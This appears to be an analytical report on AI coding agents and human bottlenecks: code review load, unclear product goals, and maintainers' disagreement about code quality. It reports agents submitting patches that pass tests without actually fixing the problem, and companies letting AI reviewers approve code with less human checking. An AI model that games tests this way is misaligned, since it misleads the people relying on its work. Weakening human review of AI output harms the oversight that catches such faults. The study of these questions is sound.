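Spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold, from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times. The cost per pull request therefore went from about $1.60 to about $19. Spending is still modest next to a salary, since $856 would buy less than six hours of work at the rate METR paid developers in its 2025 trial. But these figures leave out Cursor, which the company also paid for, and the time people spent reviewing.

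### Who read the code

The company's total pull requests grew 3.1 times, faster than output per person, because more people were contributing. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
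| A human approval with no comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests tripled while the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%, so the number with a comment rose by about two-thirds. By the same calculation, the number that no colleague reviewed grew roughly ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

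For the slowest tenth of merged pull requests, the time from the first commit to the merge rose to at least 66 hours in 2025 and then fell back in early 2026. For merged pull requests that got a written human comment, the same measure peaked near 114 hours and then stayed around 73, compared with about 63 before the surge. Overall waiting times fell because fewer changes went through careful review, and late in the period the company started letting some pull requests pass on AI review and automatic approval. In the terms of Demirer and colleagues' model, the company kept up by no longer requiring a person to check all of AI's work, not because each person got much better at checking it.

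AI-written pull requests that people reviewed took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge than other requests of the same size by the same author. They received about 9% more human comments but no more rounds of revision.

### Relief or a weaker check

One reading is that the company found a bottleneck and removed it with little loss of quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) stayed flat or fell slightly. If careless approvals had let in more faults, developers should soon have returned to fix their AI-written changes. They did open more fixes within a week, but they opened more pull requests overall, and the difference between fixes and new features was 0.3 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

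AI reviewers have also become quite good. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects, each containing a bug that people had later confirmed and fixed. The best AI reviewer, using a model from July 2026, named the bug among its first five comments 71.9% of the time, compared with 47.7% for a model from February. The researchers picked about equal numbers of bugs that human reviewers had caught and missed, so the sample can't show how often people catch bugs. The best AI reviewer found 64.2% of the bugs that human reviewers had missed.

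The other reading is that the company weakened the checks that would have revealed the harm. A high merge rate means little once approval is easier to get. Engineers revert a faulty change only after someone notices the fault, and fewer people were reading the code. Reverts also catch only changes that fail visibly and quickly, so they miss small errors, outages that engineers fix some other way, and code that becomes harder to change over the years.

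The AI reviewers used during the study were also weaker than the best ones now, since the February model was among the best available when the data end. Yang and colleagues' agents did up to 25.5% worse on two large private codebases, where fewer bugs were visible in the changed lines alone and more depended on knowing the project. Even on public code, the original human reviewers caught bugs that the best agent missed. Between them, they found 82.1% of the total, about ten points more than the agent found alone. People were also better at spotting code that would be hard to maintain.

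Surveys suggest that less thorough code review is widespread. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Of those asked how things had changed since AI began writing code, 47% said their reviews were more often less thorough than they wanted, and 19% said this happened less often. One interviewee said that people "want an approval, they don't want a review". Using AI to review was not associated with finding it easier to keep up, although 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews.

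Open-source projects look similar. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found that leading AI projects received fewer human review comments per line as they produced more code. In the popular projects covered by *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 84% of pull requests written by agents had either no recorded review or only a review by an agent. A missing comment does not prove that nobody read the code, and some of the case company's approvals without comments must have followed a careful reading.

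Chen and Stratton found that bug reports per developer did not rise, but that gives little reason to expect the same here. Review at the firms they studied became slower and stricter after agents arrived, which may be why the faults did not get through, whereas review at this company became faster and less strict.

The evidence makes a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, because developers would have had to undo changes that broke the product, but slower damage remains possible. Before the email, colleagues commented on 39% of pull requests, and a year later on about half that share. Many of the old comments may have been unnecessary, AI reviewers may now make them, or the problems they would have caught may remain in the code. Customers' bug reports and outage records could help distinguish these explanations, but He and colleagues had neither.

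Other firms can now make the same choice by changing a setting. In September 2026, GitHub announced that administrators can allow its AI reviewer to approve code changes (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The option is off by default.

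## Unclear product goals and usability

A firm that reviews code quickly can still build a feature that nobody wants or that customers can't work out how to use. Some software professionals think problems like these are now the main limit on what AI can add. They argue mostly from experience, and the few measurements cover only parts of their argument.

### Deciding what to build

In *How to Get Through the Product Management Bottleneck*, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, compares coding agents to the typewriter, which made writing easier but left writers stuck on what to write. He argues that agents quickly build whatever a specification describes, so the delay moves to deciding what goes into it, especially in young projects. Ng therefore wants product managers, who make those decisions, to know their users well enough to decide quickly and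 mostly by instinct.

Ng describes a debate in his team over which of four features users would prefer. The team surveyed about 1,000 users, and the answers contradicted his guess. Ng still doesn't think a team should simply build what a survey favours, because surveys can be flawed and take time. He would use the result to correct his picture of the users, and rely on that picture for this and later decisions. The example is weak support for this advice, since his guess was wrong. It supports his main point better, because nobody on the team knew what users wanted, and writing code faster would not have helped them find out unless they had built all four features and watched people use them.

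Leonardo Stern, an engineer at the travel booking company Agoda, reached a similar view. According to InfoQ's *AI Coding Assistants Haven't Sped up Delivery*, he wrote that AI had raised the output of individual developers but that whole projects had sped up only modestly, because the hard work now lies in specification and verification. He draws a lesson about team size. If the most valuable work is agreeing on what a program should do, then talking is the job and no longer an overhead. Five people can agree on the awkward cases in a way that fifteen usually can't. (Five people form 10 pairs who might misunderstand each other, and fifteen form 105.)

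Stern wants engineers to write precise specifications and then check the results against evidence, such as tests, without reading every line of code. Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, makes a similar recommendation in SE Radio's *Marc Brooker on Spec-Driven AI Dev* (2026). He would use the specification to generate the code and the tests, including tests that check whether a rule holds across many generated inputs.

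The industry figures that InfoQ cites alongside Stern's post come from the Faros AI analysis and support only half of his claim. The analysis found slower reviews, which is evidence about verification, but it did not measure how long teams spent deciding what to build.

The developers Engineering Enablement interviewed were less senior but gave the same explanation. One said that most of a task "isn't the actual coding" but turning a fuzzy problem into a clear one. Others blamed other teams, change management and regulation. One of them estimated that AI might cut a four-day task to three days, which wouldn't triple the number of pull requests.

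### What a one-line request leaves out

Suppose a customer of the invoicing firm writes, "Please let us export our invoices." Someone has to settle at least the following questions to get the feature right.

| Decision | One sensible answer | Another sensible answer | Who would know |
|---|---|---|---|
| File format | Printable copies | A spreadsheet | The customer's accountant |
| Which invoices | All of them | Only those on the screen | The customer |
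| Cancelled invoices | Leave them out | Include and mark them | The customer's accountant |
| Tax | One total | A column for each tax rate | The customer's accountant |
| Who may export | Any user | Administrators only | The firm's security staff |
| Very large exports | Make the user wait | Email a link later | The firm's engineers |
| Buyers' contact details | Include them | Leave them out | The firm's lawyers |

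A developer who writes this feature by hand runs into each choice and can ask somebody about it. An agent can make all seven choices without mentioning any of them. If it gets each choice right 90% of the time, and the choices are independent, it gets all seven right only 48% of the time. At 95% per choice, that rises to 70%. A model that guesses better therefore helps a lot with this kind of request, and much of the difficulty comes as much from the model's limits as from the person who wrote only one line.

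Better guesses about what the customer wants help less when people disagree. If the customer wants buyers' contact details in the file but the firm's lawyers want them kept out, an agent has no single intention to infer. Better guesses also help less when the customer doesn't yet know what she wants. She may realise that she wanted monthly totals only when she opens the spreadsheet, which is why Brooks argued that clients need to try a version first.

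Some programmers who work with agents daily describe similar trouble with their own preferences. They may write several paragraphs to explain one small but delicate change, and they discover some of their preferences only when the agent's code violates them. If they had written the code themselves, they would have applied those preferences without noticing.

### How much a vague request costs

*AM-Bench* (2026) compares how agents perform when they get a full request and when some of its information is missing or ambiguous. When the goal was unclear, agents completed the task 57.2 percentage points less often. When the background was unclear, they used about 66,600 more tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), probably because they went looking for the missing information, but they did not succeed more often. When a constraint was unclear, such as a rule that only administrators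 may export, agents were more likely to break it.

Leaving information out lowered success more than wording it ambiguously did. Yet agents with missing information sometimes finished more often, or used fewer tokens. A likely reason is that missing information, unlike an ambiguous phrase, gives an agent nothing to investigate, so the agent confidently finishes the wrong thing.

Agents could ask users to clarify their goals, but they mostly don't. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users, which differs from coding but raises the same problem. On tasks that involved finding information, where users most often left a requirement unsaid, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model asked in more than 5%. The questions were often poor. Of the 609 questions from all the models, 24% concerned something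 the user had left out, and 53% concerned something the user had already said. Attempts with a question did better than attempts at the same task without one for four models, and worse for five.

*Asking What Matters* (2026) suggests that models can learn to ask better questions. The paper describes a model trained to ask questions before an agent starts a software task, favouring relevant questions that a user can answer. The model matched the performance of GPT-5, a 2025 model, at 36.8%, while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. Asking more questions either did not change the results or made them worse, because the extra answers gave the agent irrelevant material. Extra questions also take up the user's time, which is supposed to be the scarce resource.

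These experiments measure something narrower than what Ng describes. *SWE-Clar* (2026) tests models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 on 100 new programs with incomplete requirements. A language model plays the client, and the finished program has to pass a fixed set of acceptance tests, so somebody has already decided what the right program is. This kind of test can show how well an agent draws out an existing goal, but not how long a real firm takes to form one.

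### Has anyone measured the delay?

The closest thing to a measurement comes from DORA, a Google Cloud research programme that surveys software professionals every year. DORA's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) asked respondents how far they agreed that creating value for users was their focus, that users' experience was their top priority, and that focusing on the user was key to the business. The estimated effect of greater AI use on reported team performance ranged from a large decrease for teams with the lowest user focus to a small increase for those with the highest.

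We would expect that pattern if AI helps teams that know what they are aiming at and speeds up the others in the wrong direction, but also if teams that care about users are better run in general. Respondents rated both their own focus and their team's performance, and the researchers prefer to call their results comparisons, not effects. The questions are also about attention to users, and a team can care a great deal about its users and still disagree about what they need.

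Queues could offer a sharper test, because work piles up in front of a bottleneck and the steps after it run short of it. If product decisions were the limit, developers would be running out of approved tasks and reviewers would have spare time. But at the firms Chen and Stratton studied, waits for review grew by more than half in the year after agents arrived, so review was probably a tighter limit than product decisions at most of them. The limit could have moved elsewhere at a company like the one He and colleagues studied, where AI took over much of the review.

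Developers who run short of good tasks might not look idle, though, because they would probably fill the time with smaller jobs. The shortage would then appear as more pull requests of little value. Hua's finding that developers kept giving newer models the same kind of work would fit this explanation, but it would fit others too. Jellyfish's project records could show whether lists of approved work have been shrinking since agents arrived. Until somebody checks, there is little direct evidence that unclear goals limit output, and the case rests largely on the testimony of people who build software.

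### Are the tools themselves easy to use?

The usability of the coding tools themselves also matters, because an awkward tool takes up the time it was meant to save. Brookings' *How AI-powered software development may affect labor markets* describes an early study of 21 programmers who solved coding tasks with Copilot. They spent nearly half their time dealing with the tool, much of it checking and editing its suggestions. Checking AI output and waiting for it took a much smaller share of the time in METR's 2025 trial.

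Agents need less attention per line of code, but developers now often run several at once. In *The Orchestration Tax is You*, the software engineer Osmani argues that a person can attend to only one agent at a time. He finds that reviewing four agents' work in one sitting takes much less effort than checking one, leaving, and coming back having forgotten the context. He therefore lets work pile up a little, and has each agent provide a passing test or a screenshot to show that the routine parts work.

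If an agent works for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of a person's time, one person can keep at most five agents busy, because checking all five takes 25 minutes, a full cycle. If the person also needs 5 minutes to remember what each agent was doing, every check takes 10 minutes and the maximum drops to three. With a better model that works alone for two hours between 10-minute checks, one person could run thirteen agents. But this assumes that two hours of work takes no longer to check than 20 minutes of work, which is doubtful unless the agent does much of the checking.

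Surveys differ on whether AI tools have made work smoother. In 2025, DORA found no measurable link between AI use and friction at work, but it did find less friction among AI users whose employers had a clear AI policy and among those whose teams worked in small batches. Atlassian, which makes Jira, reported less favorable results in 2026. According to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026), the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week dropped from 68% to 26% in a year, and only 28% noticed less friction than before AI. Engineering leaders reported spending more time than developers did on managing and correcting AI output.

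This is hard to reconcile with METR's 2026 survey, whose respondents thought AI's benefit had grown over roughly the same year. Atlassian's drop might come from a different mix of respondents, or from developers who have forgotten how long tasks took without AI and now measure their savings against last year's tools. Developers judged their own speed badly in METR's trial, so neither survey shows reliably whether the tools save more time than they did before.

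Some of the problems are product faults. Jackson and Meng (2026), in *challenges of AI-based software development*, note that a developer on a $200-a-month Claude plan can hit its usage limit within an hour, and that the limit varies with the time of day and is hard to predict. They also cite a bug in January 2026 that charged $660 for a task with an estimated cost of $3. Vendors can fix faults like these, but skill takes longer to acquire. One developer interviewed by Engineering Enablement had more than 1,000 hours of practice with agents and still felt there was much to learn. The developers who complained of immature tools and missing skills generally expected both problems to be temporary.

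### Do people use the software that AI helps to make?

The same slides describe a toy app built with AI in an hour. When it was first run, nobody could register as a user, and an attempt to have Claude fix the problem hit the usage limit. Any tester would have found that fault within a minute. Few careful tests have examined whether AI-built programs are harder to use in general. The best large-scale evidence is indirect and concerns whether people use new programs at all.

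Demirer and colleagues counted the new apps that appeared each month in Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store (which offers add-ons for the Chrome browser) and SourceForge (an older site for desktop programs). They left out apps owned by large platform companies such as Apple and Google, which often come pre-installed. To measure use, they added up the installations that each month's new apps received in their first three months on Google Play and the Chrome Web Store. Apple doesn't publish installations, so they counted ratings instead. They had no usage figures for SourceForge.

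| Marketplace | New apps per month, earlier | New apps per month, latest | Total use in first three months | Share with almost no audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App Store | 30,000 to 50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | about 100,000 | roughly stable | from 79% to 86% |
| Google Play | 42,000 (January 2025) | about 60,000 | roughly stable | rose slightly |
| Chrome Web Store | about 5,000 (2023) | about 13,000 | falling, as before agents | from 18% to 31% |
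| SourceForge | | no acceleration | no data | no data |

"Almost no audience" means fewer than 10 ratings on the App Store, 100 downloads on Google Play or 10 downloads on Chrome. The number of new apps grew much larger in two of the stores and recovered somewhat on Google Play after years of decline, but total use of new apps did not increase.

Other counts also show the supply of new apps growing, with some reservations. 9to5Mac's *App Store sees 84% surge in new apps* cites figures from the data firm Sensor Tower showing that the number of new apps grew 30% in 2025, to nearly 600,000. That followed a 46% fall between 2016 and 2024, so developers still published about 30% fewer apps in 2025 than they had nine years earlier without AI. Google Play was also adding about twice as many apps a month in mid-2020 as it is now. The cost of writing code can't have been the only reason developers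 published fewer apps in the years between.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) studies packages, the components that developers publish for other programmers to reuse. Growth in new packages on four public registries slowed in the two years after ChatGPT appeared and picked up only when coding agents arrived. The study also found 16.46 million public commits credited to an AI tool in September 2026, 19.8 times as many as a year before, though some of that rise may be because more tools now label their own work. *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026) is more sceptical about AI's effect on existing packages. Those published after ChatGPT received about 13 updates in their first year, compared with 6 for those published in 2014, but the figure had already reached 10 by 2019, probably because developers had automated the publishing of updates.

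### Poor apps or slow discovery

Demirer and colleagues offer two explanations for the flat usage. The extra apps may be worse, because AI makes publishing easier and people release ideas with little market or stop before the testing and polishing that would win an audience. Or the apps may be as good as before but unable to find users. Search rankings, recommendations and people's free time don't grow when the number of apps doubles, so each new app gets a smaller share.

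The data fit both explanations because both predict more apps, the same total use and more apps with hardly any users. Telling them apart would take a measure of quality that, unlike counts of ratings and installations, doesn't depend on how many people found the app. One candidate is the share of people who still use an app a month after installing it. If that share had fallen, the new apps would be worse, and if it had held steady, discovery would be the likelier problem.

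The distinction matters for the human bottleneck because polishing an app is part of making software, and a better model might do more of it. Customers' limited attention restricts demand, and no improvement in development would change that. Time may also be part of the explanation, since the data run only to early 2026, barely a year after agents became common, and a good app can take more than three months to build a user base.

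Demirer and colleagues also rule out the possibility that the extra apps benefit people by suiting their tastes better, since a growing share reach almost nobody. That conclusion is too strong, because the number of apps that find users can rise even as their share falls. On the App Store, the share that reached ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%. If the number of new apps doubled over the same period, say from 50,000 a month to 100,000, the number that reached ten ratings rose from 10,500 to 14,000. On Chrome, the number of new add-ons would have to grow by only 19% for more of them to reach ten downloads than before.

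Successes on that scale would hardly show in the totals. If a month's new apps collect a million ratings, 3,500 extra apps with 20 ratings each would add only 7%, which is easy to miss in a figure that varies from month to month. Small audiences can add up, as other economists found with AI-written books on Amazon, but in the app stores they had not visibly done so by early 2026. The data rule out a wave of new hits. They provide little evidence about modest gains for many small groups of users, and none about programs that people write for themselves or that companies use internally, since those never reach a store.

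### Prototypes, questions and tests

The best reply to the argument about goals is that AI also speeds up finding out what people want. A customer who can't say what she needs from an export can often say what is wrong with one she can see, and the firm can now show her three versions in the time it once took to write the specification for one. Developers told Engineering Enablement that they use agents for quick proofs of concept, and one had built a new service to test an idea while working on something else. If that is common, AI speeds up deciding what to build as well as coding it, and deciding can't be treated as a separate step that takes a fixed amount of time.

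This reply is in some tension with the advice of Stern and Brooker. A precise specification helps when a team already knows what it wants, but writing one too early can commit the team to the wrong idea. A team that doesn't know what it wants would do better to build a rough version first and write the specification after learning from it. The risk is that someone may keep the rough version. The developer who built the new service admitted to not having looked at its code.

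Models can also do some of the research into what users need, by asking better questions, reading usage records and comparing designs. Ng notes that online advertising already works like this, since an automated system tries out huge numbers of ads and learns from what people click, with no product manager judging each one. That doesn't show how well models can make broader product judgements, and even a perfect judge would need users' reactions to learn from. Using models to simulate those users can be misleading. In *PersonaCUABench*, 78% of the simulated users' answers added details that the task didn't contain, and 9% contradicted the task. Agents that received a contradictory answer scored 0.14 on average, against 0.29 for the rest.

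A firm may have too few users to test every design an agent can produce. Suppose the invoicing firm has 3,000 customers, 10% of whom switch on payment reminders, and an agent designs ten versions of the settings screen in a morning. If the firm shows each version to 300 customers, it has a good chance of detecting an improvement over the present screen only if a new version raises the share to about 18%. With two versions and 1,500 customers each, it could detect a rise to about 13%. Advertisers with millions of viewers can test almost any idea, but a firm this size has to choose a few bold ones.

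## Disagreement about what good code is

A feature can do exactly what the customer asked for and still fail code review, because programmers disagree about how code should be written. If settling those disagreements requires people, then people will limit output no matter how good the models become.

### Two correct solutions

Suppose the invoicing firm's program has a 20-line function that emails receipts, and an agent has to add payment reminders. The agent could copy the function and change the wording, or it could rewrite the function to send any kind of message and use it for both receipts and reminders. Both versions send the right emails and pass the same tests.

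Some teams would reject the copy because, if the law later requires a new footer, somebody has to remember to add it in two places. Other teams would reject the rewrite because it changes receipt code that already worked, and because reminders and receipts may soon need different rules, which would fill the shared function with exceptions. The better choice depends on how the program will change, which nobody knows yet.

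Programmers disagree about many other choices:

| Question | One view | Another view |
|---|---|---|
| A customer has no email address | Stop with an error, so that somebody notices | Skip the customer, record the problem and carry on |
| How much to test | Test what the customer sees | Test every function separately |
| What to call a number | "days", since the context is clear | "days_before_first_reminder" |
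| Size of a change | One pull request for the whole feature | Five small ones that are easy to read |
| Understanding | Somebody must be able to explain every line | Passing tests are enough where little can go wrong |

Teams rarely write down what they consider good code. Most of the rules have exceptions that are hard to state in advance, and a team whose members already agree has little reason to record the rules. Developers instead learn them from colleagues' comments on their code.

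In the files they write to instruct agents, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, developers mostly record facts and commands and leave out the judgements that reviewers argue about. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 2,300 such files. About two-thirds described the program's architecture and 62% gave the commands for building and running it, but only 14.5% mentioned security. In another sample, 249 of 300 popular projects told agents how to run the tests, but far fewer explained what to test or how to name things.

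### Would maintainers merge AI code that works?

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects. An agent reads a problem description and changes the code, and it succeeds if the change passes tests based on the original human fix. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers (the people who decide what a project accepts) reviewed 296 agent-written patches for three of these projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (both 2025). METR did not tell the maintainers which patches came from AI. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

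Out of every 100 problems, the average model's patches passed the tests on about 56, and the maintainers would have merged about 21, or 38% of those that passed. When METR gave the maintainers 47 human fixes that the projects had already merged, they accepted only 68%. Treating 68% as a perfect score raises the model's 21 to about 31 out of 56, so METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

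The 68% acceptance rate is the closest available measure of human disagreement. Maintainers would send back about a third of the changes that their own projects once accepted, though with only 47 fixes the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to nearly a half. They mostly objected to details, since they rated the average human fix as 90% of the way to being acceptable. Some rejections weren't disagreements, because the maintainers worked without the project's automatic checks and a project's standards can change over the years. METR also gave scikit-learn's two maintainers different patches, so the study can't show how often two people judge the same code differently.

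Even so, the human baseline helps explain the rejections. Of every 100 AI patches that passed the tests, maintainers rejected about 62. They would have rejected about 32 if the patches had been as good as the human fixes. The other 30 or so were rejected because the AI's patches were worse in some way, which could be a bug the tests missed, clumsy code, or a failure to follow the project's conventions.

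If an agent misses a convention that everyone on a project follows, a better model or a written rule can fix that. The agent lacks a right answer to learn only if competent reviewers on the same project would judge the same code differently.

METR asked maintainers for their main reason for rejecting each patch, which could be that it failed to solve the problem, broke other code, or was of poor quality. Poor quality covered both verbose code and departures from the project's standards. The Decoder, a technology news site, emphasised that many of the rejected patches did not fix the problem even though they passed the tests. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, many patches went from failing the tests to failing only on quality, and most of the next model's improvement was in quality. GPT-5 did substantially worse on quality than Anthropic's models. These differences suggest that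 quality is not only a matter of taste.

The gap between passing the tests and satisfying a maintainer also varied by project, from 18 percentage points at scikit-learn to 43 at pytest, after adjusting for the human baseline. One person judged all the pytest patches, so the larger gap there may be due to a strict reviewer, stricter conventions or harder problems.

Tests written to check one particular change can also reject other valid solutions, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out. This seems to have been rare in METR's study. Its maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests on 27 problems and found a valid patch for only one of those problems.

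The agents had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, and METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The models are also more than a year old. It is hard to tell from the study whether the gap is closing. The gap appeared to widen by about 10 points a year, but that trend mostly disappears when METR counts only models that were the best available at their release.

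### Broken, poor or merely different

Records of rejected pull requests are a larger but less carefully controlled sample. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests that maintainers had labelled as "slop", meaning low-quality AI output. They found 1,786 in 76 projects, which merged fewer than 1% of them. The number rose from at most a handful a month before mid-2025 to 335 in July 2026.

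The researchers read the discussions and recorded why maintainers had objected. The table below sorts the 1,161 reasons that maintainers gave into broader groups.

| Group | Main reasons, with counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Broken | Doesn't fix the problem (64), doesn't build (42) | 9% |
| Poor by most reviewers' standards | Makes no sense (122), not properly checked (67), contradicts itself (49), low quality (36) | 24% |
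| Not needed | Pointless (92), duplicates another request (76), solves a problem nobody has (46), already fixed (18) | 23% |
| Local rules and taste | Breaks the project's AI policy (141), ignores its contribution guidelines (88), wrong size (37), maintainer opposes AI code (9) | 24% |
| Suspicion of the author | "Looks AI to me" (117), author's profile (82), author never replied (20) | 21% |

Only the cases about local rules and taste could support the claim that human disagreement is the limit, and most of them don't. In 229 of the 275, the author had broken a rule, for instance by not disclosing the use of AI or by ignoring the form for new requests, which is not a dispute about what good code looks like. Reviewers might also disagree about whether a change is pointless or solves a problem nobody has. Moving both kinds of cases into the taste group would raise its share to 36%.

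These are the worst AI contributions, so the shares are weak evidence about AI code in general. Two projects account for about 42% of the sample, and many maintainers gave no reason.

Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) studied more ordinary agent work in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* Projects had merged 63% of the 9,799 agent pull requests that a person had commented on. The researchers examined 353 of the rejected ones. In 36%, the agent had clearly failed, for example because a test failed or a reviewer said the change didn't work. Another 31% were rejected for process reasons, such as being a duplicate or getting no follow-up. The remaining 33% showed no visible reason and could include disputes over taste.

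*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) attributed fewer such rejections to faults in the code. Only 22% came from problems in the code and 3% from an incorrect solution, while the largest group consisted of pull requests that reviewers had abandoned. A reviewer who runs out of time is also a human bottleneck, but the cause is a lack of attention rather than disagreement about the code.

Local conventions may take up reviewers' time more often than they block a change. Reviewers requested or made corrections in 15% of the merged requests that Peralta and colleagues examined. The corrections commonly involved missing tests, the settings for automatic checks, or the project's conventions, rather than whether the change worked.

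The best evidence that local standards matter comes from *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' attempts to make programs run faster. Projects that had previously merged at most 40% of agents' pull requests accepted 33% of these fixes, while projects that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. Among the Copilot fixes that people closed without comment, the accepted and rejected ones had descriptions of similar length and changed similar amounts of code. Acceptance seems to depend heavily on the project, but projects with high merge rates may also give agents easier tasks or let people approve their own agents' work, as most developers in Hua's sample did.

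Strict projects can't be the only explanation, though. A study cited in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) found that projects merged pull requests made with Claude Code less often than ones the same developers wrote themselves.

Reviewers probably don't often argue openly about an agent's code, because several people rarely review the same work. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida and Hou, 2026) analysed 25,264 agent pull requests from mid-2025 and found that one person usually both reviewed the agent's code and made any corrections. When that person also requested the work, the agent has to satisfy only one person's preferences.

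### Are projects arguing more?

If disagreement were holding projects up, their discussions should have grown longer. *Engineering Signals of Human–AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (Li, Ye and Olowoniyi, 2026) covers all 33,228 merged pull requests of vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for running large language models. Average comments per request rose from 0.87 to 3.63 at vLLM between 2023 and mid-2026, and from 0.74 to 2.81 at SGLang between 2024 and mid-2026. The typical request stayed at roughly 20 added lines. The monthly ratio of merged to opened requests fell from 0.69 to 0.54 at vLLM and from 0.70 to 0.62 at SGLang.

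That looks like growing friction, but AI may have little to do with it. Li and colleagues could not tell which requests AI had helped to write. They found almost none from automated accounts, but developers usually submit AI-written code under their own names. vLLM also grew from 12 contributors a month to 274, and newcomers need more explanation. The count leaves out comments attached to particular lines of code, where people would argue about names and duplication. The last ratio is not an acceptance rate, because many requests merged in one month were opened in an earlier one.

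*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* compares agent-written and human-written pull requests in the same projects. People visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the human-written ones, so the low rate of human review for agents' work was largely typical of those projects. But 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix a formatting error, compared with 1.6% on human-written ones. A reviewer can now type an objection and leave the agent to do the rework, which makes a project's conventions easier to enforce.

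### How much should style matter?

Many developers who complain about AI code object to the work it creates for others. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) analysed 1,154 posts from Reddit and Hacker News. One developer described a team of six reviewers receiving 30 pull requests a day. Another felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (2026) describes how, in January 2026, curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended its rewards for reporting security flaws because unfounded AI-written reports took up too much of reviewers' time.

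Baltes and colleagues collected the posts by searching for the phrase "AI slop", so they can describe the complaint but can't estimate how many developers share it. The posts also date from 2025, before the recent models came out.

Other developers care less about how code looks. Stern, the Agoda engineer, would check programs against tests without reading every line. The case for caring less is strongest for code that only models will edit. People avoid duplication partly because they forget to update the second copy, and they choose names carefully because the next reader is short of time. An agent can search the whole program for copies in seconds. If these developers are right, some reviewers now reject code for faults that no longer matter, and a project could remove part of the bottleneck by relaxing its standards. METR also expects that maintainers' standards may shift as agents write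 and review more of the code.

The argument has limits, because an agent can miss a copy whose wording has changed, and confusing code can mislead a model as well as a person. It also doesn't help where a person has to answer for the program, which most reviewers still seem to want. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, who did not treat AI authorship alone as a reason to reject a change. They wanted a limited scope, a reason that made sense for the project, testing beyond the automatic checks, and someone to maintain the code after it was merged. Of 118 AI policies among GitHub's 1,000 most popular projects, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions and 74% required a person to be involved.

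### Written rules, formatters and review standards

Developers can try to remedy this by writing their conventions down for the agent. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written a file of instructions for agents. Four agents attempted each task with the developers' file, with an AI-generated file, and with no file. The developers' files raised the share of tasks solved by an average of 2.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance, and the AI-generated files lowered it by about 2. Both kinds of file led the agents to run more tests and search more of the code, which raised costs by up to about a fifth.

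The agents did follow the instructions. They used one installation tool 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. But Gloaguen and colleagues counted a task as solved if the code passed its tests, and tests don't check whether code fits a project's habits. Their result is a reason to doubt that written rules make code more correct, but it leaves open whether the rules make maintainers more likely to accept the code, which is the question here. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) has the same limitation. It also found no gain in correctness, though the study was too small to rule out a gain of less than about 10 points.

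Voria and colleagues wrote scripts to check whether 6,541 changes that agents had made in 268 projects followed individual instructions. Agents complied more often than not, but they followed some instructions consistently and others essentially never. Writing down a rule that agents ignore achieves nothing unless something else enforces it. *Agentic Agile-V* (2026) recommends keeping instruction files short and up to date, and tying each rule to a check that a program can run. According to *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026), 42% of popular projects with instruction files keep them in several formats for different tools, so a team that changes a rule may have to change it more than once.

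Automatic formatters go further by rewriting spacing and line breaks in one standard style, so nobody has to argue about them. Related programs flag unused code or forbidden patterns. METR's maintainers worked without such checks, so a few of their objections might have disappeared in normal use. But a formatter can't decide whether the reminder feature should copy the receipt function, and nobody seems to have measured whether formatting AI code makes it more likely to be accepted.

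Review standards that a team has agreed on cover more of the real disputes. Baltes and colleagues read posts about teams that refused to review more than 500 lines at a time, or required authors to check their own AI-written code first. A size limit should help, since every pull request that reviewers rejected for its size in the sample of *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) came from an agent. Rahman and colleagues cite a study in which projects that adopted explicit AI policies had more disclosure and fuller discussion in review.

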